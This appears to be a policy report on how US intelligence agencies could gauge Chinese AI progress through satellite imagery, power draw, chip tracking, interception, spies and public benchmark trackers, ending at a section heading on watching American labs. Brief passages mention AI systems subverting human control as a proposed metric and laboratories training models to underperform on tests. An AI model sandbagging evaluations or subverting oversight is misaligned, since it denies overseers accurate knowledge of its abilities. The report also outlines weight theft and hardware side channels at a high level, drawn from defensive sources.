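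On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet the acceleration threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it declared that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall direction. METR's measurement could not have settled the matter, because its confidence interval includes values on both sides of 2. An intelligence agency that set a similar threshold would do better to report a range than to announce that a laboratory had or hadn't crossed it.

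Whether progress will keep accelerating is even less certain, because one year of faster progress is too little to show that it will keep compounding. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement.

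Other measures might reduce reliance on a company's rating of itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert human control, and capital's share of research spending. That share should rise if a laboratory spends more on computing and less on people because AI is doing their work, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive.

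An outsider could try to estimate capital's share for a Chinese laboratory from its chip purchases and hiring. Computing use might give another clue. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time in August. Work on that scale takes a lot of computing power, although an outsider could mistake it for the computing used to serve customers. For most of what METR examined, an agency would need a source inside the laboratory or access to its records.

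## What could agencies collect on a foreign AI project?

METR could examine Anthropic's research because Anthropic let METR's staff in. A Chinese laboratory would not do that for the CIA, so an American agency would have to study the laboratory from outside or get access secretly.

Research on how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty already covers many of the methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten. A country could use five of them without the other side's consent: satellite and aerial sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five need inspectors or specially designed chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers more methods and rates how feasible each one is.

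Inspectors checking a treaty would have to find almost every site big enough to break the rules, whereas an intelligence agency trying to give warning could miss several data centres without much harm if it found the leading project. The agency would then have to judge how good that project's AI was. Verification researchers have proposed many ways to check the work inside a known data centre, but most need the owner's cooperation, which a spy agency would not have.

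Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of visual satellite images, infrared images, human sources and financial intelligence as "high", and think a government could put each into use within a year. Because "high" means only that they know of no major technical obstacle, a method with that rating can still fail to find a hidden site. They also assume political will comparable to the American response to 9/11, and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

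Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list national intelligence among six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. They think a country may be able to use it alone, but that its effectiveness is unclear. They treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

| Means | What it could reveal | What it would leave unknown | Published view |
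|---|---|---|---|
| Visual satellite images | Location, rough size, stage of construction | Whether the site is for AI, and who uses it | Scher and Thiergart: high feasibility |
| Infrared images | Whether the site is running | What the machines are doing | Scher and Thiergart: high feasibility |
| Electricity data | A limit on the number of chips | Purpose, except for hints | Wasil and colleagues: possible without consent, but coarse |
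| Chip purchases and smuggling | Number and type of chips, sometimes the buyer | Where the chips are now, and their use | Scher and Thiergart: high feasibility for financial intelligence |
| Intercepted communications | Plans, deadlines, purpose | Whether the speakers are right | Baker and colleagues: unclear effectiveness |
| Network access | Methods, test results, perhaps the model itself | What the next model will be able to do | Baker and colleagues: unclear effectiveness |
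| Human sources and defectors | Anything the person's job lets them see | Whatever colleagues keep from them | Scher and Thiergart: high feasibility; Baker and colleagues: unclear effectiveness |

### Satellite and infrared images

A large data centre is easiest to recognise by its cooling. Its chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, which the operator must remove with rows of chillers or cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings over about 200,000 square feet have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A powerful data centre can fit into one of the smaller buildings, so a cooling tower there is a reason to examine the building more closely.

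Cooling towers are only a reason to look again at a building, because most buildings that have them are not data centres. If one in 10,000 of the smaller buildings were a large data centre, and every such data centre had towers, analysts would find about 300 buildings with towers for every 10,000 they checked, and only one would be a data centre. They could shorten the list by looking for large arrays of cooling units on the ground, since many ordinary buildings have smaller units on the roof. Koopmanschap and Barten would use satellites as a first filter and confirm the results by other means.

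One open study supports the view that satellites can reliably find large sites. It tested a program for recognising data centres, which found every large site in the sample and missed all four small ones. That is too little evidence to establish how large a site must be to be detected, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than anyone has published. Sites that are small, dispersed or deliberately hidden are generally harder to identify.

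Infrared images record heat, so they might reveal a large data centre hidden from ordinary cameras. Wasil and colleagues find them particularly promising because the heat from so many chips is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart point out that a data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature day and night, since its chips never stop running. That would distinguish it from an office block, but not from a chemical plant that also runs all night. Infrared is probably most useful once analysts suspect a building, because it can show whether the machines inside are switched on.

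Visual images offer the earliest notice, because analysts can watch a building go up and its power equipment arrive before anyone trains a model there. Images add less once the site is finished. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites could tell an AI data centre from any other kind. Epoch AI has a similar problem even in an open country like the United States, where it maps data centres from commercial images and public records. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that a perfect analysis of a site may leave it "in the dark about who uses it, and how much they use".

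### How much power a large project draws

Electricity gives analysts a way to estimate how many chips a site holds. In April 2025, Pilz and colleagues reported that Colossus, a supercomputer belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, ran 200,000 AI chips on about 300 megawatts (MW). That gives a figure for each chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment:

300,000 kilowatts / 200,000 chips = 1.5 kilowatts per chip

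A site with 100,000 similar chips would therefore draw about 150 MW. Scher and Thiergart use the manufacturer's specifications to estimate about 130 MW for 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 1 kilowatt per chip, which gives 100 MW. So an analyst who measured a steady 150 MW could infer anything from 100,000 to 150,000 chips of that generation.

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If a site's chips were two years newer than the analyst assumed, the site could do about 2.6 times as much computing on the same power. Electricity data are therefore much more useful when another source has reported what kind of chips a project bought.

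A 150 MW site draws enough power to supply roughly 140,000 American homes, at the rate Scher and Thiergart use. In 2023, researchers estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 MW, although Koopmanschap and Barten note that this was probably an undercount, partly because Chinese sites were missing. Few ordinary data centres would resemble a 150 MW site, which draws 15 times as much power as the smallest in that count.

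Other industries also use this much power. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and the largest can draw up to 500 MW. Like an AI data centre, a cryptocurrency mine is full of computers that run day and night. Metal smelters, chip factories and paper mills also draw steady power, though analysts could usually use photographs to distinguish them from data centres.

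If analysts were confident that a 150 MW site held 100,000 AI chips, they could also estimate the largest model it could train in a given time. Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, and the whole site spends 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) on one training run:

100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

That is about 30 times the computing that went into the most powerful models of 2024, which Wasil and colleagues put at around 10^25 operations. But this is an upper limit, because the owner might divide the chips among dozens of experiments, rent them out, or use them to answer customers' questions.

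An agency would first have to get the electricity data. Wasil and colleagues suggest either stealing records from the grid operator or using devices that measure activity on the grid. A site that generated its own power might not appear in the operator's records.

Infrared images would then do little more than confirm the site's size, because they measure the same power after the chips have turned it into heat. A delivery record for 100,000 AI chips would be much better evidence that the site was for AI.

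### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a project may not have one large building to find. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

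Chip tracking works best when manufacturers cooperate, and Scher and Thiergart envision a treaty in which countries would declare their chips. Without a treaty, an agency tracking a rival's chips would have to rely on customs records, payments and informants. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in AI chip imports that a region's known data centres could not explain. They also suggest modelling chip checks on Blue Lantern, a State Department program that monitors what foreign buyers do with American weapons and military equipment. But customs records would not show chips that a country made for itself.

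Researchers know much more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI counted 20.2 million of the most advanced AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. Its survey of large data centres covered sites holding only 15 per cent of the chips. About 1.1 million of the chips it could not trace to a company had Chinese owners.

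Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They offer this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips would be enough for ten secret projects of 100,000 each, so an agency would have to cut the figure by at least 90 per cent before it could use the count to rule out even one.

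Smuggled chips are missing from official trade figures, so an agency would need sources among the dealers and shipping companies that handle them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes tracking smuggled chips as a particularly valuable job for intelligence, since a government might supply a secret project through unofficial channels. Smuggling is weak evidence of an AGI project, because export controls give any Chinese business that wants American chips a reason to smuggle them. A shipment to a company with close ties to the army and no customers would be more suspicious.

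### Why the size of a site says little about its AI

An agency that finds a site and counts its chips can estimate the laboratory's computing power, but what the laboratory achieves also depends on how well its researchers use the chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that improved methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

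Suppose two Chinese laboratories each have 100,000 chips, but one uses methods two years ahead of the other's. The more advanced laboratory could train a model that the other would need 900,000 chips to match. Their data centres would look the same from orbit and draw the same power, so an analyst who ranked the laboratories by their data centres would rate them equal.

A better training method might consist of a few pages of code and some advice on preparing the data, which thermal imaging and import records would not reveal. A test result showing that a model can do a scientist's work is also just a number in a file. An agency can learn about either only from a person who knows about it, a computer that stores it, or a conversation about it.

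Baker and colleagues think that measuring changes in a site's power use could help distinguish developing a model from running it for customers, but that the measurements are too coarse to show what kind of model it is. Scher and Thiergart doubt that even this distinction could be made if the operator were trying to deceive observers. Even if it could, learning that a laboratory was training a model would tell an agency little, because AI laboratories do so most of the time.

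### Intercepted communications and network access

Intercepted communications are a good way to learn what a project is for. A call between a laboratory director and a minister might reveal a deadline, a budget or a military customer, which satellite images would not show. Scher and Thiergart suggest intercepting the communications of chip producers and data centre operators as well as AI developers.

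People can be wrong or dishonest in private too. A director asking a minister for money has much the same reason to exaggerate as a company addressing its investors. Messages among engineers about a failed training run would be more reliable evidence, if the agency had analysts who could understand them.

Outsiders know little about how often interception would succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study it in detail, but they expect that a careful operator can suppress the signals, as with other ways of detecting small sites. This limitation matters less for an agency that already knows which laboratory to watch and wants to know what its staff are saying.

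Access to a laboratory's computer network could reveal the most about its AI, because the code, training records, internal test results and weights of the finished model are all stored on computers. With a copy of the weights, an agency could run its own tests instead of relying on the laboratory's scores. It would still know little about the next model, and its testers might miss some of what the stolen model could do.

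Most public discussion of this kind of spying comes from people trying to prevent it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how attackers might target American data centres by working out secrets from the hardware's electrical emissions, tampering with equipment before it is installed, or copying the weights out through a network. The institute thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against spying on its emissions, though independent researchers find this difficult to study.

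Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the Commerce Department drafted restrictions on the sale of Chinese equipment for American data centres because of the security risk, but that the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. This concern suggests that American agencies might find similar weaknesses in China. But it is poor evidence of how well a particular Chinese laboratory protects itself, and a secret military project would presumably take more care than a company.

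If the laboratory discovered the intrusion, it would probably improve its security, and Beijing might see the operation as preparation for sabotage. Baker and colleagues count the adversarial nature of national intelligence among its drawbacks. Another drawback is that other countries find the intelligence hard to check. To convince allies that a warning was true, an American president might have to reveal how the agency got its evidence, and could lose the source by doing so.

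### Human sources and defectors

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, discusses what officers who recruit spies should do about AI but makes few claims about what they do now.

A large AI project gives intelligence agencies many people to approach. Baker and colleagues counted 287 publicly credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini models. The developers' lists probably leave out many others who know something, such as the staff who build and maintain data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions equipment vendors and cooling technicians.

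What a source can report depends on their job. A cooling technician might know that a new data hall has opened and roughly how much heat it produces. A purchasing manager could report how many chips have arrived and from whom. Neither would probably know how well the newest model performed in tests. An agency would need a researcher or senior manager to learn that, and a laboratory can closely watch a few dozen such people.

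A government could reduce the risk of leaks by confining its most sensitive work to a small group of people it had vetted and kept under surveillance. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that disguising a data centre or putting it underground would probably take more contractors than building it openly, and any of them might talk. They are more worried about automation. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know how a model works, although someone will still have to run the organisation and maintain the buildings.

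Some insiders might volunteer information. Wasil and colleagues propose rewards and secure ways to report, and cite the $83 million that an American financial regulator paid to three whistleblowers who exposed misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. This precedent is encouraging for watching American companies but weak for watching China. The law supported the Merrill Lynch whistleblowers, whereas a Chinese engineer who contacted the CIA would be committing a serious crime.

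A treaty restricting AI development would give another reason to expect insiders to volunteer information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that states would probably sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI, and that some of them would report violations. Without a treaty, an engineer working on AGI in Beijing is breaking no agreement and may be proud of the work.

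A defector, someone who leaves the country and tells its rivals what they know, can speak more freely than a source who still works on the project. Analysts can question a defector for weeks and go back over anything they did not understand. But defectors may exaggerate their importance to win protection or money, so an agency would want to check their claims against other evidence, such as chip deliveries and photographs of the site.

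Defectors' knowledge stops on the day they leave. A defector who left six months ago could still explain how the laboratory trains its models, who makes the decisions and what the staff expected to happen next. But if the laboratory was moving as fast as the leading companies, the defector might never have seen its best model.

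## How much do public trackers see, and what would classified collection add?

An intelligence agency can download and test many of China's published AI models because they are open-weight. Public trackers, organisations that measure AI progress from open information and publish the results, often test these models within weeks of release. Secret collection is worthwhile only where it adds to what the trackers already provide.

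### How the trackers work

METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's research, also measures time horizons. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then works out the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours.

With this method, METR can't reliably measure a horizon much longer than its longest tasks, so a model that completes almost all of them might have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. This limit could also mislead an analyst comparing two countries. Once the leading American models reached it, their measured horizons would stop rising, and a Chinese model that was still improving would appear to catch up.

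Epoch AI combines results from 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It also maps large data centres, but the map covers only a small share of the world's AI chips.

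Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It found separately that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The two comparisons overlap because many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and some American companies release open ones.

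The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests American and foreign models with a method borrowed from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates the model's ability (*θ*) and the task's difficulty (*δ*) together. The chance that the model solves the task is:

1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. It compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Its method measures a model's ability and a task's difficulty on the same scale, and a model has an even chance of solving a task when the two are equal.

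DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only two months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train a model on questions that resemble a public test, deliberately or by accident, but they can't do that with a test they have never seen.

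CAISI chose its tests before it had the results, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But it is part of a government that is competing with China, so a sceptic might want a second opinion. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides one for cyber skills, which it tests with 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole computer networks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released nearly seven months earlier on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

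UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have been catching up. It trusts its results on short tasks more than those on simulated networks, because it has only a few of the networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But it warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump that two American models made in April 2026.

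CAISI got similar results when it tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber skills matched those of an American model four months older, and its overall ability matched that of one six months older. A week after the Chinese company Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, the two institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is less certain because it rests on a single benchmark.

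None of these tests can detect a project that has released no model. Georgetown University researchers look for such projects in Chinese government notices, newspapers and institute websites. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the "general artificial intelligence" platform in Wuhan that the earlier Georgetown team had missed in 2021. A second group in the city, led by Peking University, has built a "social simulator" in which software agents act out life in a virtual society. Its developers hope AI will develop into AGI by learning in such environments. Hannas and colleagues think this work could matter far more than DeepSeek, although it has attracted little attention outside China.

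Their own figures give some reason for doubt. Wuhan's main AI computing centre had reached 400 petaflops, or 400 quadrillion operations per second, by September 2024. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, that equals about 1,000 advanced chips, while xAI's Colossus had 200,000 the following spring. Wuhan would be a likely place for AGI to appear only if the developers' approach needed far less computing power than large language models do, which they believe but have not demonstrated. Chinese documents can reveal that a project exists and what its leaders hope for, but they are poor evidence of whether it works.

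### How far behind is China?

| Tracker | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
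| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |

These estimates suggest that China's published models are roughly four to eight months behind, with a smaller gap in cyber skills than overall. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

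Other estimates show a much smaller gap between China and the United States. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that put DeepSeek's best score on the LiveBench test in October at 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic, a difference of about 3 per cent.

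A small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability if the test is easy. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. On its scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a gap of 460 points multiplies them by:

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On an easy test where DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent, GPT-5.5 would be expected to score 99.8, a lead of less than 3 points. On a harder test where DeepSeek's model scored 50 per cent, GPT-5.5 would be expected to score about 93, a lead of 43 points. The calculation simplifies by assuming that all the tasks draw on one general ability, but it explains how one analyst could call the gap between the two models almost closed while another put it at eight months.

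Converting scores into months is also difficult because new models come out at irregular intervals, so there may be no American model with the same score as the Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three solutions: count from the American model that scores just above the Chinese one, count from the one that scores just below, or fit a smooth trend to each country's scores and compare the trends.

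Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, and GPT-5 Pro, which had scored just below it, was six and a half months old, so the lag could fairly be described as either figure. Estimates can differ by more than this. Epoch's average lag for open models is four months, but the corresponding average gap is 8 index points, which would take about seven months to gain at 14 points a year.

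Errors in the scores matter more than the choice of method. Epoch gives K2.6 a range of 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range it would be more than eight months behind, and at the top it would be ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The true uncertainty about the gap is probably smaller, because the ranges for most recent models extend upward by a similar amount, which suggests that they share many of the same errors.

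Rankings also go out of date quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third in July to ninth by mid-September in one worldwide ranking of AI models.

Even a perfect measurement of published models would leave out what a government most wants to know. The trackers compare release dates, but a laboratory may finish a model months before releasing it. The gap between the laboratories themselves is:

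published lag + American delay − Chinese delay

If the published lag is eight months, and American companies hold their models back for three months and Chinese companies for one, the actual lag is ten months. If a secret Chinese project had already held back an equally good model for 11 months when the public Chinese model came out, it would be level with the Americans. Outside testers sometimes see unreleased American models, but not Chinese ones.

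### DeepSeek as a test case

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. The company said that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and that it had spent far less than American companies. The release shook stock markets and surprised officials in Washington, although people outside government had been writing about DeepSeek for some time. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* reconstructs what those officials could have known.

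The hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in 2023. Chinese newspapers and websites soon published enthusiastic profiles that mentioned the company's aim of building AGI and its 1,950-square-metre office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. Its headquarters were in Hangzhou, where the city government offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year toward the cost of computing. SemiAnalysis, an American firm that studies the chip industry, published several articles about DeepSeek's abilities. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot as early as autumn 2024. In November DeepSeek released a public preview of R1, and in December it released V3, the model on which it built R1.

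The Cipher Brief argues that analysts could have found DeepSeek by following these signs, but the early ones did little to distinguish it from other companies. Many start-ups say they want to build AGI, and an office of that size is ordinary. Hangzhou's subsidies might have drawn an analyst to the city, but dozens of other companies there would have looked just as promising. The SemiAnalysis articles and the November preview were much better evidence because they concerned what DeepSeek could do. An analyst who took them seriously could have given the president about two months' warning.

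An accurate warning to the president would have been that a Chinese company was a few months behind the best American reasoning models and might be spending much less to keep up, not that China had overtaken the United States. On Epoch's index, R1 scored 139.3, compared with 136.6 for o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024, and 142.7 for the full o1, from December.

Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations later said R1 had surprised them. Oliver Guest, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), wrote that many policymakers "seemed to be completely caught off guard", even though some public sources had pointed to DeepSeek months earlier. Hannas and colleagues concluded that the United States and its allies had no reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI.

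In July 2025 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, spoke to The Washington Times (2025) about the agency's preparations for AGI. According to the newspaper, he said that the intelligence community had historically not monitored technological and economic targets effectively enough, and that the president and the CIA's director wanted to change this. His admission is important because agencies seldom volunteer their weaknesses. But the newspaper paraphrased him instead of quoting him, and he described a general problem without saying what the CIA had known about DeepSeek.

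Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies failed to notice DeepSeek, because their reports are classified. The officials' surprise has at least three possible explanations:

- No analyst had understood what DeepSeek was doing.
- An analyst had understood it and mentioned it in a report that never reached senior officials.
- Senior officials had received a warning and had ignored or forgotten it.

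An official might also have known all about the model and still been surprised when share prices fell. The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that the agencies did some early research but never turned it into a warning. That inference is reasonable, but officials would have been about as surprised if the agencies had issued a warning that nobody read.

If the officials were telling the truth, they didn't know they had been warned, so by Grabo's standard the agencies failed to warn them, whatever was in their files. But the agencies may still have collected the facts and understood them. If they missed DeepSeek, they need better analysts or sources, whereas if they spotted it, they need a better way to get the president's attention. Congress's intelligence committees could find out which it was by asking for every report that mentioned DeepSeek before January 2025, with its date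 and recipients.

### What secret collection could add

Secret collection would be most valuable for learning about models that Chinese laboratories have finished but not released. If a laboratory usually waits three months before releasing a model, a source inside it could give about three months' extra notice. In DeepSeek's case, that might have more than doubled the warning available from public evidence. If a laboratory never released its best model, a secret source might provide the only warning.

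The public trackers depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish. If Beijing told its leading laboratories to stop releasing models, CAISI would have nothing new to download, and the published lag would appear to grow even if the laboratories were speeding up. Beijing might well give such an order because it thought one of the laboratories was close to AGI. Public measurement would then fail when leaders needed it most, and an agency that only then began looking for sources would be years too late.

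Secret collection could also help analysts spot deception. Public testing is good at catching a company that exaggerates, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's two-month claim, but much worse at catching one that hides its strength. If a laboratory released a deliberately weakened model, or trained a model to do badly on certain tasks, CAISI would report an accurate score for the model it had been given. A laboratory's score on an unpublished test therefore sets only a lower limit on its ability.

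Trackers also can't learn much from a score about how a laboratory achieved it. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted abilities from advanced American models by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. A Chinese laboratory that has mostly been copying will probably stay a few months behind, because it needs an American model to copy. It could have the same score today as a laboratory that has found better methods of its own and might overtake the Americans. American companies can see suspicious activity on their own systems, but intercepted messages might reveal how much a laboratory relies on distillation.

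Public trackers also miss some computing power, including chips that Epoch couldn't trace. A source close to the Chinese government might learn whether officials were gathering those chips for a single project.

Some of the most useful findings might be negative. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, observes that tests have consistently shown China behind, yet many Americans still worry that it has a secret advantage. Public tests can't settle that worry because they wouldn't reveal a secret advantage. An agency with good access to China's main laboratories could report that it had looked for one and found nothing. The president would still have to judge how thorough the search had been, keeping in mind that the 1964 search for a second Chinese reactor was incomplete.

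### What classification costs

The first drawback of classifying an estimate is that fewer experts can criticize it. CAISI published the scores, error ranges and method behind its DeepSeek estimate, so DeepSeek's own engineers could look for mistakes. A classified estimate has far fewer readers, and the people who know most about training AI models mostly work for companies and have no security clearance. The analysts who overestimated the Soviet uranium shortage might have done better if more geologists had read their work.

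Security rules also limit who can do the work. In *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) complains that the rules exclude many qualified people for having lived in China. These people are often the best able to read a Chinese technical paper or judge whether a laboratory director is exaggerating. SCSP adds that the rules have slowed the adoption of commercial technology and even made it harder for intelligence analysts to use the government's own collections of public material.

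The Cipher Brief describes a similar obstacle to talking with companies. Intelligence officers have to go through a burdensome approval process before contacting experts in American industry, because their agencies treat these conversations as intelligence collection. An analyst who wanted to know whether R1's claimed cost was plausible might have waited weeks for permission to ask an engineer at an American laboratory, who could have given a good answer in an afternoon.

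Classification also makes results slower to write and share. CAISI and its British counterpart took a week to publish their assessment of Kimi K3, but several agencies must agree on a National Intelligence Estimate, and analysts may have to remove details before showing it to an ally or a company. Cybersecurity teams at hospitals and banks can use the British estimate that open models are four to seven months behind to judge roughly how long they have to prepare, but they couldn't use a more accurate figure if it were classified.

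Publishing can also make later collection harder. SCSP points out that foreign organisations learn how outsiders use their websites and respond by moving pages, restricting access or deleting material. Some Chinese sites now require a real name, a local phone number and an official identity number. CAISI makes a sensible compromise in its software tests by keeping the questions secret and publishing the scores. An intelligence agency could similarly publish its estimate of the gap while protecting its sources, although outsiders would have to take more of the estimate on trust.

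### Would a new intelligence body help?

SCSP proposes two new organisations. An open-source body would collect, buy and translate public and commercial information from abroad. It might be an independent agency, a new member of the intelligence community or a coordinating office in the ODNI. A National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center would study rivals' companies, technologies and supply chains, and warn the government and American industry about threats. The Cipher Brief proposes pursuing the same goal by expanding an existing ODNI office for economic security and emerging technology, which could then write its own analysis and decide what to collect.

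| Task | Who does it now | What a new body would add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing published models | CAISI, UK AISI, Epoch, METR | Very little |
| Reading Chinese sources | Georgetown and a few others, in occasional reports | Continuous coverage by permanent staff |
| Getting past Chinese access barriers | Private researchers, with difficulty | Trained collectors with legal and technical support |
| Combining public and secret evidence | Intelligence agencies | More analysts, and a clear duty to do it |
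| Directing spies toward gaps in public knowledge | Intelligence agencies | Better knowledge of where the gaps are |
| Warning the president | Intelligence agencies, but no public tracker | A named office to answer for a missed warning |

Funding another team to run benchmarks would waste money. There is a stronger case for a new body to read Chinese sources, because Georgetown's researchers publish only occasionally and nobody is obliged to act on their findings. From the 1940s until 2013, the US government published translations of foreign media, which academics used to study China and other closed societies. SCSP wants to revive the service, partly so that outside experts can spot things that officials have missed.

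The last row of the table matters most in light of DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis had written about the company, but it had no duty to brief the president and no means of doing so. A techno-economic center would have both. But its supporters also want it to follow fusion power, biotechnology, quantum computing, supply chains and the theft of trade secrets. AGI could easily become a minor subject there, with one or two analysts, as Indian nuclear testing was in 1998. Assigning someone in an existing agency to read the public trackers every week and report anything important would fix much of the DeepSeek problem at almost no cost.

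Congress has been slow to reform open-source intelligence. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that the House's major reforms did not make it into the final version of the previous year's intelligence bill. The more modest 2026 House bill would require the director of national intelligence to report how much money and how many staff the agencies devote to open-source work, and would encourage the agencies to share more of that work. The report would at least show what the agencies already do, which anyone deciding whether to create a new body should know first.

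SCSP also suggests an experiment that would cost much less than a new agency. Small teams would use only public and commercial information to answer the same questions as the agencies' regular analysts, and the agencies would compare the teams' answers with their classified reports. If the questions covered Chinese AI, the comparison could show how often secret evidence changed the answer. After a year or two, the agencies would know whether they needed more spies in Chinese laboratories or more people reading Chinese websites.

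## May US agencies watch American AI labs?

Even an agency that cared only about China would need to know what American labs had achieved, because the true gap between the two countries depends on how long each one's companies hold back finished models. The CIA is allowed to spy on Chinese companies to learn how long they wait but, with few exceptions, not on American ones. Yet the American companies have the most advanced models and matter most to a leader who fears losing control of AI.

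### What outsiders learn late

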